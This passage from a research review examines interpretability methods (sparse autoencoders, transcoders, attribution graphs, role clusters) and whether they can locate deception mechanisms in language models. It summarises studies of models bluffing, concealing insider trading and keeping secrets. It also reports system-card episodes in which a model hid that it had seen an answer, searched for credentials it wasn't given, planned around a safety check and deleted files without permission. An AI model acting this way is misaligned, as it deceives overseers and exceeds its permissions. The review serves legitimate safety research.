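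The comparison is demanding in that the controls are other secrecy features that had already passed a steering test. But it also favours the chosen pair, because steering multiplies a feature's own activation and so does nothing to an inactive feature. The chosen features appeared in 95 and 86 prompts, and most of the others appeared in far fewer, so steering the others had fewer chances to work. The paper's reported p-value of less than 0.001 is also too low, because a ranking against 28 controls can't give one much below 0.03.

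The result is still useful because it shows that a topic feature can also be a producing feature. The model has to represent the word as secret to keep it secret, and forcing the secrecy features far below zero probably disrupts that representation. In the lying game, nobody tells the model to lie, so it may not need any feature for the concept of deception. That could be why features chosen by label controlled behaviour in the secret-word task but not in the lying game.

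### Features that both promote and inhibit misconduct

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports on features in a much more capable model as it carried out long software tasks. A system card describes the tests a company ran on a model before release. The findings on features come from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic says the worst behaviour was less frequent and less severe in the final version.

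The researchers searched transcripts from training by picking SAE features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then flagging transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active. They discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it, because the same feature can be active both when deception, for example, is the topic and when the model is deceiving someone.

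Some features seem to follow what the model is doing. In one episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active before the answer appeared. After it appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the margin.

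The timing makes these more than general topic features, though the episode is one of two cover-ups that the researchers chose to study. It is also uncertain exactly what such a feature tracks. In another episode, features for secrecy and policy violations were active while the model planned to get around a safety check, but a tool that translates activations into words described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of avoiding the check and did not show that the model regarded it as wrong.

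Steering showed that strengthening such a feature can either increase or reduce misconduct. In one episode, the model searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered that approach and worked on the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often described the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misconduct more frequent and a larger one led to refusals.

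Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. On this account, a small increase in activation makes the action more salient, and a large one triggers refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense. But the top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had cosine similarities of only 0.13, so this is weak evidence for the explanation. The steering results don't depend on the explanation being right.

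Features with mixed effects on risky behaviour are a problem for role profiles as well as for labels. A profile with one number for each downstream link doesn't show whether such a feature makes risky behaviour more or less likely, because the feature may drive some later features that promote the action and others that promote refusal. The balance between them depends on the context and on how active the feature is.

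Emotion directions had effects their names would not suggest. One experiment used transcripts in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Each transcript was cut off just before that point, and the model continued from there under steering. Adding directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while adding directions for frustration or paranoia made them less likely. Without steering, calm directions were also more active before destructive actions than before a pause for thought.

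Calm directions seem to have increased destructive actions by making the model less likely to stop and reason before acting, since reasoning tended to make the risks more prominent. Directions for being cautious, analytical or perfectionist increased reasoning and reduced destructive actions. This contrasts with the earlier finding that desperation could drive blackmail, so negative emotions don't always make a model behave worse. Destructive actions aren't the same as deception, but an auditor who searched for labels such as "malice" would have missed the influence of calmness.

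allthings.how, a technology website, describes a related result for Claude Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models. This is a second-hand account, but it would be another case in which representations with no obvious connection to deception influence how much of it occurs.

Roles may also change as training continues. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It also found no clear relation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activation during that stage. A role profile from one version of a model may therefore be out of date for the next.

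Later system cards add some evidence about tracking. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes still took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that they were transgressive. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It complied more often with instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low.

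### Tracing back from the decision to deceive

All of these studies started from a concept and looked for features that matched it. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) started instead from deceptive behaviour. They looked for the sentence in a model's written reasoning after which deception becomes likely, then for the components that matter at that sentence.

The models played a card game that rewards bluffing, guided an explorer through a maze, recommended investments, sold used cars and negotiated job offers. They weren't told to deceive, but deceiving gave them an advantage in each setting. Simple rules determined whether an answer counted as deceptive. In the card game, for example, an answer was deceptive if the announced rank didn't match the cards played.

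To find the decisive sentence, the researchers kept the reasoning up to sentence $k$, let the model continue 50 times from there, and recorded the share of deceptive outcomes:

$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{\text{number of deceptive continuations}}{50} \qquad\qquad \Delta_k = \hat{p}(k) - \hat{p}(k-1)$$

A sentence counts as a deceptive commitment if $\Delta_k$ is above 0.3. Suppose 10 of the 50 continuations from just before a sentence are deceptive, and 30 of the 50 from just after it are. The rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so $\Delta_k$ is 0.4 and the sentence counts.

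| Model | Deceptive traces with such a sentence | Average position in the reasoning | Attention heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 32 (4.1%) |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 8 (0.8%) |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 64 (3.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 128 (8.3%) |

In three of the four models, most deceptive traces contained no such sentence. The model may have been inclined to deceive from the start or become so gradually, and a method that detects sharp changes won't explain those cases.

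The words of the reasoning predicted commitment poorly. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four of the settings and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the words scored 0.54 at best, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used attention patterns scored between 0.64 and 0.73, and the most useful information was where the model attended and how this shifted from one sentence to the next. An activation label based on the vocabulary of deceptive passages in one setting might therefore not apply in another.

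The last column of the table gives the number of attention heads the researchers identified as important. For each deceptive commitment, they took an honest sentence that the model could have written at the same point. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence, replaced the output of certain heads with their output on the honest one, and measured how much less probable the deceptive sentence became. They used bluffing games to find the smallest set of top-ranked heads whose replacement at least halved the deceptive sentence's probability, and kept that set fixed afterward.

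On new bluffing games, the replacement lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 45 to 75 per cent, depending on the model. Replacing the output of the same heads in the other four settings lowered it by 31 to 77 per cent. Replacing the output of random sets of heads usually had an effect below 15 per cent. Replacing the original heads' output with output from unrelated deceptive sentences also had a smaller effect, so the reduction wasn't due to disruption alone.

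The experiment doesn't show that these heads are specific to deception. Information from one sentence might make any incompatible sentence less probable, even when both are honest. A good control would be a choice between two honest options, such as which of two equally good investments to recommend. Merrill and Srivastava leave it to future work to test whether other kinds of commitment, such as to a wrong solution, use the same mechanism.

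The effect on behaviour was also much smaller than the effect on single sentences. In Qwen-7B, the share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent when the researchers steered the selected heads for the first 50 tokens after a chosen point in the reasoning. The model could still return to deception once the steering stopped, so stronger or longer steering might reduce deception further. The maze setting also counts every move off the shortest path as deceptive, including honest mistakes.

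The approach still avoids a weakness of the lying game and the secrecy study. It selects components by their effect on the decision, so it can find a component that has no label. But it ranks all heads by a single effect, so two selected heads could do different jobs, such as retrieving the hidden card and choosing what to announce. Telling those jobs apart would require comparing what each head reads and what it affects.

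### Why a lie may not reveal a deceptive mechanism

Tracing back from a deceptive output assumes there is a deceptive mechanism to find. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that this assumption needs separate evidence. He describes a system that tosses two coins, one to determine whether it trades on inside information and the other to determine whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deceit, although nothing in the system aims to mislead.

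Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. On this definition, an output can be false without being deceitful if the model is mistaken. It can also be false by chance, because software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so even a model that strongly favours the truth can produce a falsehood.

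Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a log of events and asked a factual question about it. The sampling settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, and false answers occurred even when the model favoured the true one. Measuring the probabilities before a token is chosen helps distinguish false answers produced by sampling from those the model favours.

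A preference for the false answer isn't enough to show deception either, because the model might prefer it for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. The paper's most useful test varies what the listener knows. A model playing a trader has used inside information, and its manager asks whether it had any. In one version, the manager already knows the answer. If the model conceals the truth to mislead, it should do so less when the manager can't be misled.

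On average, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the manager didn't know. The effect was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point). This supports a mechanism that is sensitive to what the listener knows, at least under some phrasings.

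A last experiment tested where the strategy comes from. Giving the model only a motive for concealment had much less effect than also telling it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding that instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that even a real deceptive mechanism doesn't show that the model has a deceptive objective of its own, since the objective may come from the prompt or the training data.

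This last point matters for judging a model's character, but less for finding features. A feature that helps produce lies is worth finding wherever the strategy came from. A lie to which the model assigned a low probability is still a lie to the person who reads it, and over millions of conversations some such lies will occur. The distinction between output and mechanism matters more when researchers choose which examples to compare, because if some of the "lies" are mistakes or accidents of sampling, features that differ between lies and honest answers may have little to do with deception.

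The lying game is open to this objection because it records sampled answers to a prompt that supplies the role and the goal, and it doesn't vary what the other players know. Merrill and Srivastava reduce the problem of chance by sampling 50 continuations to estimate how likely deception is at each point. But they don't vary the listener's knowledge either, so the commitments they identify could include choices that are false or unhelpful for reasons other than deception.

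### Whether role clusters have revealed deception

None of these studies clustered features by role and then found a computation involved in deception that labels had missed. The secrecy study is closest to an analysis of roles, but it chose features by label before examining their links. The steering tests on Claude Mythos Preview used features and directions that researchers expected to be relevant based on their interpretations. The search for commitment heads used no labels but didn't group the heads by role.

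Results are stronger for related behaviours. Downstream connections identified one desperation feature that led to blackmail, and ADAG's clusters showed that a user's complaint about something "ridiculous" affected harmful medical advice. Features for the listener's knowledge, the chance of being caught or the decision to stop deliberating might be similarly important to deception, but none of the experiments tests this directly.

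A direct test could start where the model commits to deceiving someone, trace the features that contribute to that commitment, and cluster them by their causes and effects. Researchers would then remove each cluster in two versions of the same scenario, one where the listener can be misled and one where the listener already knows the truth. Removing a cluster that helps the model mislead people should have a much larger effect in the first version. The removal would also have to leave ordinary choices between honest options mostly unchanged. Researchers would need to test several intervention strengths, since turning the feature for risky code either down or up reduced misconduct.

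## How far role clusters depend on the method that finds them

We can learn about deception by removing a role cluster only if the cluster reflects the model's own structure. But role clusters depend on which features the dictionary contains and which links the graph measures. If another dictionary or kind of graph gave different clusters, the clusters would partly reflect the method used to find them. Researchers have varied the dictionary, the unit of analysis and the graph, but seldom to test how role clusters change.

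### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same text in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers paired features across the two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

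Only 42 per cent of features were shared between SAEs. In larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

A feature can have a good label and still not recur in another SAE. One feature's label described abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87 on a detection test, but the feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label.

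*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. The average is probably higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the researchers compared only decoder directions. A role profile also depends on the encoder, so Paulo and Belrose's stricter comparison is more relevant here.

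Removing some of the features that kept reappearing damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features responded more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

The unstable features were fairly reproducible as a group, though. Different runs produced different directions within roughly the same region of activation space, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. A role cluster could therefore recur in a second dictionary even if none of its members did. Comparing clusters feature by feature would miss this, so comparing what the clusters do would be better.

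Transcoders, which most attribution graphs use, have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of them on a layer of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 30 per cent of the features had a close match in the other transcoder of the pair. With a million features, only about 2 per cent, or 22,000, had one. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Depending on the number of features in the transcoder, 48 to 78 per cent of the matched features were near copies of neurons.

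What the dictionary learned also depended on its starting point. When the researchers started the encoders from the directions of neurons instead of random ones, the share of features whose encoder resembled a neuron's rose from 11 to 92 per cent. Training reached the same loss faster. So two dictionaries can fit a layer about equally well with very different features.

### Dictionaries with random parts

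In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs score when they can't freely learn their features. They trained three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and another kept its encoder fixed in the same way. The third could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

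The third version performed nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. It explained 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 85 per cent for ordinary SAEs. Its labels let a language model predict activity with 88 per cent accuracy, against 90. It did at least as well at targeted edits of facts, such as which country a city is in. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on most tests, explaining, for example, only 58 and 60 per cent of the variance.

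It would therefore be wrong to conclude that random features are as good as learned ones. A cosine similarity of 0.8 also leaves a lot of freedom. If $r$ is the random starting direction, the decoder direction can be

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so a feature can have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction while still counting as close to its random start.

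The result is still a problem for role profiles. Virtual weights depend on decoder directions, so a large random component in $d$ can produce links that reflect the starting weights. Good labels and successful edits don't rule this out, because neither test measures links. Paulo and Belrose's matching rule is even looser, so even two "shared" features can have noticeably different links. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not SAEs in general, and they didn't try transcoders.

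They also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If SAEs trained on real models behave similarly, a mechanism that is rarely active could be missing from the dictionary, and no clustering method could then find it.

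### When one feature becomes several

Feature splitting is the tendency of dictionaries, especially large ones, to replace a general feature with several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew.

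Splitting can change role profiles even when the model stays the same. The invented "lying" features A and B, which matched only on inputs, had a cosine similarity of 0.59. Their main input came from feature X, with a weight of 0.9. Suppose a larger dictionary splits X into four features that are active in different contexts but write almost the same direction. A and B now have four entries of 0.9 where they used to have one, and their similarity becomes

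$$\frac{4(0.9)^2 + 0.1^2}{\sqrt{4(0.9)^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.8^2}\;\sqrt{4(0.9)^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.7^2}} \approx 0.85$$

A clustering algorithm might now group A with B, although their effects are as different as before. Comparing inputs and outputs separately, as ADAG does, would avoid this mistake. But it wouldn't help if the later features had split and two features with the same role drove different fragments.

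An early experiment with sparsely connected transcoders trained a replacement for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, in which each feature could depend on only a small set of earlier features. The researchers hoped that short lists of causes would be easier to interpret, and some were. But in some cases feature splitting kept the dictionary from finding the direction that mattered for the computation. For instance, if the dictionary has no "animal" feature, a later feature that depends on whether the text is about an animal may have to connect to separate features for elephants, lizards, cats and so on.

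The model may use "animal" in one computation and "elephant" in another, but simply adding the general feature would make the dictionary count their common part twice when it rebuilt the activations. The experiment was preliminary, and many of its features were never active, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in better dictionaries.

The type of transcoder also affects how many steps a circuit seems to have. Ameisen and colleagues studied an analogy that the model completes with Denmark. Using single-layer transcoders, they found a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it gives the "Copenhagen" features the wrong neighbours if the original model uses the longer chain.

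*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this error in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits in real language models. Regular equivalence is especially vulnerable to this error because it separates nodes whose incoming chains have different lengths.

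### Circuits made of plain neurons

Using neurons would avoid much of this trouble, since they are part of the model and don't change when someone retrains a dictionary. The usual objection is that neuron circuits are too large to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this objection on sentences where Llama 3.1 8B must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "The parents are".

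They kept a small set of units working normally and fixed all the others at their average activations. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's full preference for the right verb. About 200 neurons came close to this, roughly as few as the SAE features needed for the same result. Fixing the circuit itself removed nearly all of the preference.

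Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse for two reasons. Researchers often used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons inside it, which made circuits about 100 times larger. They also used a noisier method of estimating each unit's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than transcoder features, but they selected neurons by activity rather than contribution.

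Arora and colleagues then traced the circuit the model uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with informative labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activation of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Changing one "say a capital" neuron alone switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

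These groups closely resemble the ones that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude with a cross-layer transcoder. This is the best evidence so far that some role groups don't depend on the tool, because the model and the type of unit both differed. But the researchers knew which groups to expect and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand. The later ADAG clusters are more convincing in this respect, because an algorithm formed them.

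One can cluster neurons by role directly, without a dictionary, but most neurons are polysemantic, so a profile averaged over all text would mix a neuron's unrelated roles. A profile from a narrow set of prompts, such as questions about capitals, may describe only one of those roles. ADAG uses this narrower kind of profile.

Transcoder features can also separate things that neurons combine. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 76 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, and transcoder features combined neurons into cleaner "red" features. But the features that resembled neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoder's agreement with the real layer on how small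 changes in input affect output. The remaining features may describe concepts well but be a poor guide to how the layer computes.

### What the graph leaves out

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that attribution graphs with attention held fixed leave out how features change the attention patterns. A feature that mainly affects attention can therefore seem to have few links, or links that reflect its other effects.

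Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this information to the graph. If SAE features describe the residual stream at both positions, a head's attention score before the softmax splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features' activations at the attending and attended positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their decoder directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Further terms cover biases and reconstruction errors. Liu and Deng's scores use similar products, but these include how active each feature is on the actual prompt.

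In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about an Aunt Sally and had to predict the name after a second mention of "Aunt". The old graph showed only that "Sally" features promoted "Sally". The new graph showed that attention heads found the name partly through a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from the attention calculation in 3 to 10 per cent of heads, the model gave generic aunts' names instead. In a multiple-choice question, the step missing from the old graph was a set of "correct answer" features that drew attention to the right option. Shifting these features to another option changed the model's choice.

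Frozen attention can also hide compensation. Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect when they held the other heads' patterns fixed, probably because those heads otherwise compensate. These results come from single prompts, so they don't show how much a typical feature's links would change.

The graphs that include attention use an SAE at every layer, so links through the MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt at hand. The method also doesn't automatically explain why a head ignored other positions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) instead replaces attention heads with a larger set of sparsely active ones. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable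 parts. Either approach could supply the attention entries that role profiles lack.

Reconstruction errors remove other links. A graph represents each error as a node with no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the answer back to the prompt with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37 per cent with single-layer ones. When they gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features.

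Pruning then removes many of the remaining links. The next table shows how the threshold changed the graph's size and Completeness for a single acronym prompt. Completeness is the score Birardi also used.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Two features can look alike in the 55-node graph because pruning has removed the neighbours that distinguish them. Features that stayed inactive are missing from the graph at every pruning threshold, even if their inactivity matters. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and the graph for a correctly answered question wouldn't normally show them.

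The choice of prompts matters for a similar reason. The three "Digital" features share a role in the acronym graph because only the letter D matters there, but they might have different roles on a prompt about capitalization. Removing a feature can also have different effects in different contexts, so a cluster from one task describes only what its members do in that task.

### A test for real roles

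None of these studies clustered features by role, changed the dictionary or graph, and checked whether the same clusters came back. A test that separates real roles from artefacts would need several parts:

1. **Fixed clusters.** Researchers form the clusters and write down what removing each one should do before they intervene on anything.
2. **Matched labels.** For each role cluster, they build a comparison group of features with similar activation labels, in the same layers and with similar activity.
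3. **Shuffled links.** They exchange links among features in the same layer, keeping the number, strength and sign of each feature's links, and run the clustering again. This shows what the algorithm finds when the pattern of connections is random.
4. **Fresh prompts.** They measure effects on prompts that played no part in the clustering and that use different words for the same task.
5. **A second dictionary.** They repeat the analysis with features from another random start, and preferably also with neurons.

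The effect of a feature can be the list of logit changes that follows its removal. Features in the same group should have similar effects on the same prompts. Let $G_{\text{role}}$ be the average cosine similarity between effects within the role clusters, and $G_{\text{label}}$ the same average within the label groups. The quantity of interest is

$$T = G_{\text{role}} - G_{\text{label}}$$

If $T$ is positive, role predicts effects better than the label does. To see whether chance could explain the difference, researchers would calculate $T$ again for each of $N$ shuffled networks:

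$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } T \text{ at least as large as the observed value}}{1 + N}$$

If 9 of 999 shuffles reach the observed value, $p$ is 0.01. For the second dictionary, researchers would match clusters by their effects on the output, since many individual features won't have counterparts. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder would be another useful control. If its clusters did equally well, a high $T$ wouldn't be evidence that the dictionary had learned the model's own units.

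Published studies meet parts of this standard:

| Study | Matched labels | Groups fixed first | Shuffled links | Fresh prompts | Second dictionary or unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, downstream features | Yes | No clusters | No | No | No |
| Lindsey and colleagues, capitals circuit | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Arora and colleagues, neuron circuits | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
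| Arora and colleagues, ADAG | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Merrill and Srivastava, attention heads | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Goel and colleagues come closest to the comparison with labels, but they ranked single features and had only ten groups. Merrill and Srivastava's tests on new games and in other settings are the clearest use of fresh prompts, but their heads form one set rather than several clusters with different roles. ADAG's clusters for medical advice come from variants of the same prompt the researchers tested them on. The neuron study found the capitals groups again with a different unit, but it also used a different model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the unit.

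Shuffled links are the only part that none of the five studies includes, and they require no new dictionary. The capitals task would be a sensible place to start because researchers already know which groups to expect. Llama 3.2 1B has open single-layer and cross-layer transcoders, so researchers could compare their clusters with each other and with clusters of the model's own neurons.
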